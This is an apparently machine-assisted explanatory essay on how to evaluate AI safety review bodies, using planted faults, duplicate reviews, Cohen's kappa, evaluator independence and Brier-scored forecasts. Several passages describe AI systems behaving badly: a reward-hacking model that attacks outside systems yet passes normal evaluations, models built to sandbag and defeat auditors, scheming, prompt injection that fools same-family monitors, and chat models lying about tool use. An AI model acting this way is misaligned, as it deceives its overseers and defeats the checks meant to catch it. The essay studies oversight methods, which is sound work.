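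The largest of the three experiments involved 607 reviewers at the BMJ. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, which is 29% to 33% of the major errors inserted. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, so chance is unlikely to explain the low averages.

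Several reviewers would find more errors than one. If each had an independent 29% chance of finding a given error, at least one of three reviewers would find it 1 − 0.71³ = 64% of the time. In practice the gain is likely to be smaller, because an error that is hard for one reviewer to find tends to be hard for the others too.

Schroter and colleagues also randomly assigned reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training. Training had only a slight effect on how many errors they found. A later Cochrane review of ten studies concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. An AI review body that gets a poor result should therefore not assume a short course will fix it.

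The BMJ experiment also shows why "found" and "stopped" need separate scores. One of the inserted errors was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments, which can undermine a whole trial. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection had noticed this error, compared with less than 40% of those who did not recommend rejection. So some reviewers recommended rejection without noticing the error, and others noticed it but did not recommend rejection.

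Callaham, an emergency physician, compared editors' ratings of reviewers with the reviewers' performance on a fictitious manuscript. Highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones. Reviewers' rates of recommending acceptance were only weakly related to their ability to find flaws, so an individual reviewer's approval rate, like a whole office's, is a poor measure of skill.

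### The fictitious hip implant

In 2012, journalists from the Daily Telegraph and the BMJ tested the European Union's system for approving medical devices. *Notified bodies* (Cohen, 2012) explains that the EU has separate organizations called *notified bodies* decide whether a company can sell a device, while in the United States the FDA decides. With the help of experts, the journalists prepared documents for a fictional hip replacement, based on a banned product that had reportedly harmed thousands of patients.

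The file received provisional approval in Slovakia and later in the Czech Republic, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*. One certifier's representative told the undercover reporters that the organization was on the side of the manufacturer, not the patients. One certifier's fee also depended on whether the product passed.

The Telegraph named Hungary among the countries where certifiers were willing to approve such products. Hungarian officials investigated and found that the country's notified bodies had issued no certificate, signed no contract and made no offer, according to the government's *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate*. This finding casts some doubt on the claim about Hungary but doesn't affect the results from the other two countries.

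An evaluator can't calculate sensitivity from this test. The approvals were provisional, so a later check might have caught the problem, and reporters looking for a scandal have good reason to approach the weakest certifiers first. But the weakest certifiers matter a great deal, because a manufacturer can choose a lenient one and then sell across the whole EU, even if most certifiers are strict. AI developers who can choose their own outside evaluators can also pick a lenient one.

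The journalists also tested how the reviewers treated a paying customer, which the AI exercises did not. Someone evaluating an AI review process could do the same by having a cooperating company submit the faulty model and handle the meetings as usual.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

The main objection to all these tests is that planted faults may be easier or harder to find than real ones, and there is evidence for both. A review that catches 75% of planted faults could therefore catch 40% or 95% of real ones.

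Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that faults researchers deliberately train into a model may leave traces that make them easier to find. Medical reviewers also seem to do somewhat worse on natural faults. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which they identified a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomized trials, compared with about 30% of the errors planted at the BMJ. The comparison is rough because a missing detail in a report is different from a badly designed trial.

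Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. In the sandbagging exercise, a team built the models to defeat the auditors. A flaw that arises by accident during training may not be so well hidden.

The evaluator can reduce this uncertainty by grading the faults by difficulty before the test. The 24 faults in the worked example might break down as follows:

| Difficulty | Planted | Found | Rate |
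|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Medium | 8 | 7 | 87.5% |
| Hard | 8 | 3 | 37.5% |

The overall 75% is calculated as if the three grades were equally common. If 10% of real faults were easy, 30% medium and 60% hard, the estimate would drop to 0.1 × 100% + 0.3 × 87.5% + 0.6 × 37.5% = 59%. Nobody knows the true mix, so the evaluator should publish the rate for each grade and show how the overall estimate changes with different mixes.

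Grading how hard each fault is to find is also difficult. One method is to have a standard AI agent try to find each fault many times. In AuditBench, the agent using ordinary chat found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found excessive deference to users in only 17. When the agent could also read summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool, it found the animal welfare concern in 37 runs and the deference in 41, so the easier fault became the harder one. The grades therefore apply only to investigators with similar tools, and the evaluator should check them against the results of a few human reviewers.

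Faults taken from past incidents are less artificial. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reconstructed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as four test environments, one for each main step, and ran several AI models 64 times in each. An evaluator could take a model that repeats the harmful behavior and submit it for review. Reviewers might recognize a famous incident, though, so the evaluator would need to change the details. Past incidents also don't cover faults that nobody has noticed yet, which may be the hardest to find.

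Another option is to let the fault develop during training instead of scripting it. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained an Anthropic model on 80 tasks that it could cheat on. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, attacked outside systems in simulations to get a high score, but it was very hard to distinguish from a well-behaved model in normal behavioral evaluations. The version from before this training never made such attacks, so the pair could serve as a faulty submission and a closely matched clean one. Hacker-Opus is a strong reason to doubt that Anthropic's three-out-of-three result on open saboteurs would hold for subtler faults.

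The set of faults also needs to be updated regularly. It is hard to retest people on the same faults once they know the answers, and developers can tune auditing tools to a published collection such as AuditBench. An evaluator might replace most of the faults each year but reuse a few whose answers are never revealed, to compare one year's reviewers with the next year's.

Even with these precautions, reviewers may find every planted fault only because the set was easy. A poor result is easier to interpret, because reviewers who miss obvious planted faults will probably miss obvious real ones too.

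### The ethics and cost of unannounced tests

An unannounced test deceives the reviewers and takes time they could spend on real models. The argument for secrecy is that people behave differently when they suspect a test. For this reason, Pistillo and colleagues think such tests probably overstate how well reviewers detect faults in real reviews. *The present and future of peer review* raises a similar concern about experiments on journals and adds that informed consent is hard to obtain.

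In Godlee's experiment, reviewers who knew they were taking part in a study did not perform significantly differently from those who didn't. Knowing about the study is different from knowing that a particular paper contains planted errors. Telling reviewers that tests happen may therefore do little damage, as long as they don't know when.

A review body can ask for this general consent when reviewers take the job. In one trial of sham manuscripts, listed on Syfrah, a journal's registered reviewers could opt out by phone, by post or electronically. Letting reviewers opt out is fairer, but those who stay may be more careful than those who leave. Employees may also find it hard to refuse a test their own company runs. Publishing only group results, and not disciplining individuals over their results, would make participation less risky for reviewers.

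Someone with the power to block a release has to know about every test, so that a faulty model never reaches customers if the reviewers approve it. The evaluator should reveal the test as soon as the reviewers record their decision, before they alert a government agency or halt other work. It would be hard to justify making a model with the most severe dangers, such as the ability to help with biological weapons, just to test reviewers. The evaluator can instead give the model a harmless ability that stands in for the dangerous one, or put the fault in the documents.

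The time needed to audit flawed models varies widely. The British auditors spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 hours each. At that rate, the 36 submissions in the worked example would take 1,728 hours, about a year's work for one person. Bowman needed at most two hours for five models, which would be about 14 hours for 36, but an automated audit had already been done and the saboteurs did not hide. Neither figure includes building the flawed models. A review body with little money could start with easy faults in the documents, such as test results from the wrong build, and pay for flawed models only if its reviewers catch the easy faults.

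## Checking whether independent reviewers reach the same decision

A test with planted faults covers only the faults the evaluator thought to plant. An evaluator can also study decisions on real models, where nobody knows the right answer, by having two teams review the same submission independently and comparing their decisions.

If two teams review the same model for the same proposed use, apply the same standard for "unsafe", and reach opposite decisions, one of them is wrong. The evaluator can therefore calculate a minimum average error rate without knowing which team was wrong. If the teams disagree on 8 of 50 submissions, at least 8 of their 100 decisions were wrong, so their average error rate is at least 8%. In general, the average error rate is at least half the rate of disagreement.

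Agreement between reviewers doesn't limit how many errors they make. The teams could both have been wrong on any of the other 42 submissions, for example because they relied on the same flawed biology test. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) give the example of two committees that choose papers by the number of references, and so agree perfectly but choose badly. Cortes and Lawrence add that when errors are unavoidable, some variation may even help, because the same kind of paper then doesn't lose every time. Similarly, if every AI reviewer overlooks the same danger, it will get through every time, but if only some overlook it, others will sometimes stop it.

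### Cohen's kappa

Here are the decisions of the two teams in full:

| | Team B approves | Team B refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A approves | 38 | 4 | 42 |
| Team A refuses | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 42 | 8 | 50 |

The two teams agree on 42 of 50 submissions, or 84%, but much of this agreement could be due to chance because both teams approve most submissions. If each team picked its eight refusals at random, both would approve a given submission 0.84 × 0.84 = 70.6% of the time and both would refuse it 0.16 × 0.16 = 2.6% of the time, so they would agree about 73% of the time.

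*Cohen's kappa*, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.731) ÷ (1 − 0.731) = 0.40

Kappa is 1 when the teams always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. By a common convention, 0.40 is on the border between "fair" and "moderate" agreement, but the cut-offs are arbitrary. The disagreement is easier to see in the refusals, where Team B approved half of the models that Team A refused.

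With only 50 submissions, kappa is also imprecise. By the usual large-sample formula, the 95% confidence interval here runs from about 0.07 to 0.74.

Kappa also depends on how common refusals are. If both teams had approved 21 submissions, both had refused 21, and each had refused 4 that the other approved, they would still agree on 84%, but chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.68. Comparing the kappas of two offices with very different refusal rates is misleading, so an evaluator should publish the whole table.

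Real reviews have four outcomes, and a split between approval and restricted approval is less serious than one between approval and refusal. *Weighted kappa* accounts for this by giving partial credit when decisions are close, with weights that the evaluator should choose before seeing the results. But delay doesn't fit neatly on a scale from approval to refusal, so it may be simpler to calculate an ordinary kappa for whether each team would allow the model's release as proposed.

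### The duplicate committees at NeurIPS

The best-known experiments of this kind took place at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2014, the program chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. They divided the reviewers at random, but split the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise.

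*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They made a new random split for each paper instead of dividing the whole program committee once, and they did not tell the committees about the experiment.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to the conference | 1,678 | 9,122 |
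| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 50% | 50.6% |
| Kappa, calculated from the published tables | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The conference had grown more than fivefold, but consistency had hardly changed. The small drop in disagreement may be due to how withdrawn papers were counted. The 2021 figure includes 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews, and each counts as an agreement. Without them, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%.

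Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to differences of opinion. After they corrected for generally harsh or generous reviewers, about half of the remaining variation in scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers did not share. Safety reviewers may agree more often, since whether a model can break into a fully updated system is a more factual question than whether a paper is interesting.

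The 2021 reviewers were also inconsistent about risk. They could flag a paper for an extra ethics review, and among the duplicated papers, one set of committees flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, with only three in common. When choosing papers for a prominent presentation, they picked 29 and 25, again with only three in common. Agreement on rare decisions can be very low even when overall agreement seems acceptable, and in AI review the rare decisions are usually refusals.

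A team's confidence does not reliably predict what another team would decide. For 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions. Some of the other disagreements were mild. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted a borderline decision as consistent with the neighboring decision, disagreement fell from 23.0% to 16.0%.

An evaluator also has to find out why two teams disagreed. The NeurIPS chairs rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what they considered a fatal flaw. In two other cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Teams that overlook flaws need better tests or more time, while teams that weigh the same flaw differently need a clearer standard. To sort out such cases, the chairs showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked for comments. An evaluator of AI reviews could do the same.

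Someone must also decide in advance what happens when the teams disagree. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee accepted it, unless it had a fatal flaw, and this rule added 92 papers to the program. For a dangerous model, it is safer to let the stricter decision stand until someone resolves the disagreement. In the example with 50 submissions, this would stop 12 models instead of 8. Because this rule only adds stops, it can't lower sensitivity or raise specificity.

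### Repeated reviews of grant applications

A smaller study of grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, found even less agreement. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications in panels that copied the agency's procedure. Two reviewers' ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of different applications. The reviewers also converted strengths and weaknesses into scores differently, so two people could list similar problems and still give different ratings.

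The result is weaker evidence of unreliable review than it seems, because NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, 16 of them on the first submission. Reviewers may agree that a terrible application is worse than a good one and still be unable to agree on how to rank 25 good ones. Someone evaluating an AI review process will likewise get a low kappa if only borderline submissions are reviewed twice, and a high kappa if many obvious cases are included. Choosing the submissions for duplicate review at random from the full set avoids both problems. A body that receives only a few submissions a year should have all of them reviewed twice.

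### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

There appears to be no public equivalent of the NeurIPS experiment for AI releases. The nearest thing is an outside team's review of a developer's existing arguments. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., April 2026) presents such a review of a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six people each worked on it for about one day a week over three months, or about four person-months in total.

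*Scheming* here means secretly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. Google DeepMind had argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and enough awareness of its own situation. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both, so the company concluded that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming.

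Barrett's team disputed both steps. They countered the first with disasters that happened without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. In both cases, an ordinary change reached a powerful system and the usual controls failed. CrowdStrike is the stronger example, because Knight Capital's loss is below the team's own financial threshold for severe harm, $1 billion.

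They objected to the second step, arguing that the tests were narrow and that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. They rated the results as moderate evidence that the model did badly on these tests, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities in real use.

The team also compared its first impressions with its final findings. Before the structured review began, each member read the case alone and wrote down doubts. Together, these notes contained many of the later findings, and the members could already see that the case was incomplete. Members with more experience in AI and safety engineering spotted more problems. The structured review then took six weeks, in which the team checked each step of the argument, mapped ways the model could cause harm, and built counterarguments.

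The structured work developed the early doubts but also dropped some good ones, including that DeepMind had examined whether the model could scheme but not whether it was inclined to, and that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively. This was not a controlled comparison, because the same people did both readings and had studied the structured method the week before. Still, it suggests that several independent first readings can find problems and take little effort, and that someone should keep a list of the early doubts and check it again at the end.

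The reviewers' only contact with DeepMind was when the company clarified the main claim at the start and when it had a chance to comment on a draft. They had no description of the complete system, including its tools and safeguards. They did not know who would use the model internally, or whether "internal" meant DeepMind or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. They had no hazard analysis and could not tell whether one existed. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it as research.

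An evaluator therefore can't record this review as a refusal that contradicts DeepMind's approval. Barrett and colleagues found the argument inadequate for a high-stakes release but did not establish that the model was unsafe. They also set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it will produce more objections than a neutral reading. With full access, they might have dropped some objections or found worse problems.

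### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has had much better access to Anthropic. In its 2026 reviews of the company's risk reports, it repeatedly agreed with the conclusion but not the reasoning.

Anthropic's February report concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker one, automating research. METR agreed with this conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of what people had learned since the release, including results from its own tests.

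METR also reviewed a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the same model and again agreed with the company, which had rated the risk "very low but not negligible". Its main objection was that Anthropic's tests might miss bad behavior if the model could tell it was being tested. METR wrote that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

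Reviewers who decide before a release cannot have evidence that emerges after it. If a second team uses that evidence, it is judging a different case, and its agreement provides less support for the original decision. An evaluator could ask the second team for two verdicts, one based only on what the first team had and one that also uses what has been learned since.

The August report produced a disagreement over whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic set the threshold for research acceleration at twice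 the fastest sustained pace of progress before AI contributed much, and that the threshold counts as crossed only if AI is plausibly the cause.

Anthropic had written publicly that the speed-up was not yet a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private estimate was just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The two sides therefore barely disagreed about that indicator. They gave different verdicts because the estimate was very uncertain and so close to the cut-off. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's later estimate, for October, as about two, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3.

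The decision register should therefore record each reviewer's estimate as well as the verdict. Otherwise, a disagreement between estimates of 1.97 and 2.03 will look as serious as one between 1.2 and 3.

Nobody can calculate a useful kappa from these reviews. Anthropic and METR rated overall risk "low" or "very low" in all three cases, so if those count as one category, chance agreement is 100% and kappa is undefined (zero divided by zero). METR had also read the company's conclusion before giving its own, and people tend to stay close to a figure they have just seen. Barrett and colleagues recommend that outside reviewers identify the main risks and weak points themselves before reading the developer's assessment.

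### What makes a second opinion independent

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that independence is a matter of degree. They grade it from 0 to 3 on three scales: who controls the reviewer, which technical components the reviewer shares with the AI under review, and who could have altered the evidence. The review's overall grade is the lowest of the three.

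On the first scale, people reviewing their own work get the lowest grade, a second team under the same managers gets the next, and an outside organization that the company pays gets the third. The top grade requires that someone other than the company appoints and pays the reviewer, and that the reviewer has enforceable rights of access.

METR is hard to place on this scale because it runs on donations, but AI companies give it model access and free usage for its evaluations and research. Anthropic also chose METR, and that choice carries the same risk of leniency as a manufacturer's choice of notified body.

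In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. SE Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the standards for accountants.

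The point about authority is hard to dispute. The social ties are a real concern too, although METR published findings that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that the company had plausibly crossed its own threshold. Neither finding contradicted Anthropic's overall conclusion, so it is still unclear whether METR would contradict such a conclusion when necessary.

METR's disclosures show how much the terms can vary, even between the same two organizations within a few months:

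| Published in 2026 | What METR used | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September: test of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | Company's benchmark scores, questionnaire, one interview, 10 working days of model access | Could review and edit |
| October: review of the August report's section on misalignment | The internal version of the report only | Could veto publication and redact |
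| November: assessment of research speed-up | Extensive internal data, staff interviews | Could redact, but METR could disclose that it had |

METR (2026) did the September test under an unpaid agreement and approved the final text. For the October review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their own conclusions.

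A veto matters even when the company doesn't use it on the review in question, because readers see only the reviews that were not blocked. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, six favorable and four unfavorable, and companies block two of the unfavorable ones. Then 75% of the published reviews are favorable, compared with 60% of all the reviews written. There is no sign that Anthropic has blocked any review by METR, but anyone assessing a review process should ask how many reviews were started as well as how many were published.

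Redactions can be just as limiting. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because of a legitimate worry that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers therefore know how much they cannot check, but they still have to trust METR's judgement. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, states that the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

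In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026) argues against relying on trust. Cotra argues that if evaluators publish their evidence and methods, outsiders can tell which evaluators are competent, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Where the evidence has to stay secret, a second evaluator with the same access could read it and state whether it supports the first evaluator's conclusion. Barrett and colleagues similarly suggest that developers disclose that confidential evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted outsiders.

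### Errors that AI reviewers share

Two teams with different employers can still make the same mistakes because they use the same tools. This problem is growing as AI systems do more of the reviewing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from Claude models.

Such a review may be useful, but it is a poor substitute for one by a different reviewer. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that a malicious instruction that hijacks one AI agent also tends to fool a monitor from the same model family. AI judges tend to give higher scores to text they would have been likely to generate.

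The formula for two checks shows how much this matters. Suppose an AI agent that checks its own work misses a share p of its faults, and an AI reviewer also misses a share p. If r is the correlation between their misses, then:

share of faults that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss 20% of problems and their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), both miss only 4%. That rises to 12% at r = 0.5 and 18.4% at r = 0.9, where the second review barely improves on the first, and at r = 1 the second review adds nothing.

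Adding more copies of the reviewer helps very little. If any two reviewers' errors have correlation r, then n reviewers are equivalent to about n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. At r = 0.5, ten reviewers are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand to fewer than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.44. Using models from different companies therefore reduces the correlation between errors but doesn't remove it.

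One reason is that some faults are hard for everyone. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same software, and the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. Human reviewers can also miss the same hard cases as an AI reviewer, so the 4% figure, which assumes unrelated errors, is optimistic even for a team that includes both.

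In one calculation, Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent, using a second agent and the provider's own logs, would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. They did not measure this figure, which depends on their assumptions that 90% of the second agent's misses come from weaknesses it shares with the first and that the internal team reports only 60% of the faults it finds.

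An evaluator can measure directly how much two reviewers' errors overlap by giving both the same planted faults. Suppose each misses 6 of 24. If their errors were unrelated, they would miss about 1.5 of the same faults on average. If they miss 5 of the same faults, the correlation between their errors is 0.78, and adding the second reviewer reduces the number of missed faults only from 6 to 5. Kappa is also 0.78. Here that means the second reviewer is nearly redundant, although the same figure would look reassuring on ordinary submissions. A weaker reviewer who misses 10 of the 24 would be more useful if those errors were unrelated to the first reviewer's, because the pair would then miss only about 2.5 on average.

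## Scoring predictions made before release against later behaviour

Reviewers who agree can all be wrong, and the model's behavior after release may reveal it. But it can do so only if the reviewers predicted something definite, and risk ratings are often too vague. Anthropic rated sabotage risk "very low but not negligible", which one reader might take to mean one chance in a hundred and another might take to mean one in a million. Short of a disaster, nothing that happened later would be evidence against either reading.

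### How to write a checkable risk forecast

A checkable forecast names an event, the amount of use (the *exposure*), a period, and a probability or rate. Reviewers have to fix all four before the release. For the invented Model K, "low risk of misuse for hacking" might become:

| Part | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Event | An outside evaluator confirms that a customer used Model K to break into a fully updated system |
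| Exposure | The public chat app, with 20 to 60 million conversations |
| Period | The first 90 days after release |
| Probability | 3% |

Exposure is easy to forget but can change the answer completely. If a failure happens in a share r of conversations, the chance of at least one failure in N conversations is:

1 − (1 − r)^N

If the failure rate is one in 10 million, a trial with a million conversations has about a 10% chance of at least one failure. A launch with 50 million conversations has a 99% chance. Two reviewers could therefore agree on the failure rate and still make opposite forecasts about whether a failure will occur, because one is imagining a trial and the other a public launch.

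For common behaviors, a rate is more useful than a probability. Reviewers might predict that between 20 and 40 of every 100,000 replies will falsely claim that the model searched the web. They also have to decide beforehand how to count such replies.

The reviewers should name someone to decide whether the event happened, and give a dated copy of the forecast to someone outside the team. Otherwise, after a smooth launch, they may remember being more confident than they were. If the company changes the model or its safeguards before release, the reviewers should make a new forecast and keep the old one. They can also give a separate forecast for each release option, such as 1% for vetted business customers and 3% for the general public. Only the forecast for the chosen option will be scored, but the decision-makers can see how much the reviewers expect restricting access to help.

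### Calibration and the Brier score

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a reviewer is well calibrated, about 10% of the events they give a 10% chance will happen.

Checking calibration takes many forecasts. Suppose a reviewer gives each of ten independent events a 10% chance. If the reviewer is well calibrated, three or more of the events will still happen about 7% of the time, so seeing three happen is not enough to show that the reviewer was overconfident.

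The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures the accuracy of a set of forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Here are four forecasts, of which only the last two events happened:

| Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
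|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |

The squared differences add up to 0.60, so the score is 0.60 ÷ 4 = 0.15. Lower is better, and a perfect score is 0. Someone who always predicted 0.5 would score 0.25, which is worse.

For rare events, 0.25 is far too easy to beat. If the event follows 10 of 100 releases, a reviewer who says 10% every time scores 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual models. A useful reviewer has to do better than that:

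| | Forecasts | Events that happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 10% for all 100 releases | 10 of 100 | 0.09 |
| Reviewer B | 2.5% for 80 releases | 2 of 80 | 0.0675 overall |
| | 40% for the other 20 | 8 of 20 | |

Both reviewers are perfectly calibrated, but Reviewer A can't tell risky releases from safe ones. A's forecasts lead decision-makers to approve everything or refuse everything, whatever cut-off they choose. If they had refused every release that B rated above 20%, they would have prevented 8 of the 10 events and refused 12 releases that caused none.

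The difference between the two scores, 0.0225, measures how well B separated the releases. It is the squared difference between the event rate in each release's group (2.5% or 40%) and the overall rate of 10%, averaged over all releases. An evaluator should report this separation as well as calibration, because a reviewer can be well calibrated just by predicting the overall rate for every release.

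### How OpenAI's deployment simulation works

In June 2026, OpenAI released an unusually detailed test of forecasts about its own models. The study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used real conversations with an older model to predict how often a new one would misbehave. The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the older model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
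2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use an automated audit to search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Write fixed instructions for an AI *grader* for each kind of misbehavior and count how many replies it flags. That rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered harmful content, such as harassment, extremism or the encouragement of delusions. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished a task. They analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and the rest with three earlier models. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business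 accounts and conversations with attached files.

The comparison after release has three checks:

- *Missed categories:* did a new kind of misbehavior appear that the list did not include?
- *Direction:* did each known misbehavior become more or less common, as predicted?
- *Rates:* how close was each predicted rate to the real one?

Rates are the hardest to predict. A forecaster who predicts a rise from 10 to 12 cases per 100,000 replies gets the direction right even if the rate rises to 100.

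The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, which uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave and covers nine of the harmful-content categories. The other was to assume that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

### Results for direction and rates

The simulation was best at predicting whether a misbehavior would become more or less common. Among misbehaviors whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it was right 84% of the time. On the subset that Challenging Prompts also covers, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

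Those two percentages come from only 13 comparisons, of which the simulation got 12 right and Challenging Prompts got 7. Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts were about extremism. Its prompts had drawn no unsafe replies on that subject from any of the models, so it could not show a change. The simulation was right in all five comparisons where only one method was right. That is encouraging, but the exact 95% intervals are wide, at about 64% to 99.8% for the simulation and 25% to 81% for Challenging Prompts. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 comparisons and Challenging Prompts in 16.

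Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 category-model pairs. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 7.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some misbehaviors are over a hundred times as common as others, and anyone who knows which ones are common will get a high correlation. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates, but simply using the old rates from GPT-5.2 gives 0.87. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

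The formal comparison led to the same conclusion. It used a logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes forecasts that give a very low probability to something that then happens. The simulation beat "same as last time" in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The rate had changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation did better in 8 of those. It did better in only 3 of the other 9.

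A few categories account for most of the difference:

| Cases per 100,000 replies | Simulation's forecast | Previous model | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the large rise in lying about tools almost exactly, while a forecast based on the old rate would have missed it. But the simulation also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose instead.

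The worst error was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. A reviewer relying on that forecast would have expected the behaviour to almost disappear, but its rate more than tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

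Decision-makers mainly need warning of changes, so it matters less if predictions for stable categories are less accurate than a "same as last time" forecast. But nobody knows before the release which categories will be stable, and occasional 21-fold errors make it hard for a reviewer to decide whether to believe a predicted jump.

### Which forecasts were blind to the outcome

The evidence is strongest for GPT-5.4, because the researchers fixed those forecasts before seeing the outcomes. But they did not make the final forecasts before release:

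| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| March 6 | The team registers its first forecasts, before the release |
| March 12–26 | Users have the conversations that will provide the real rates |
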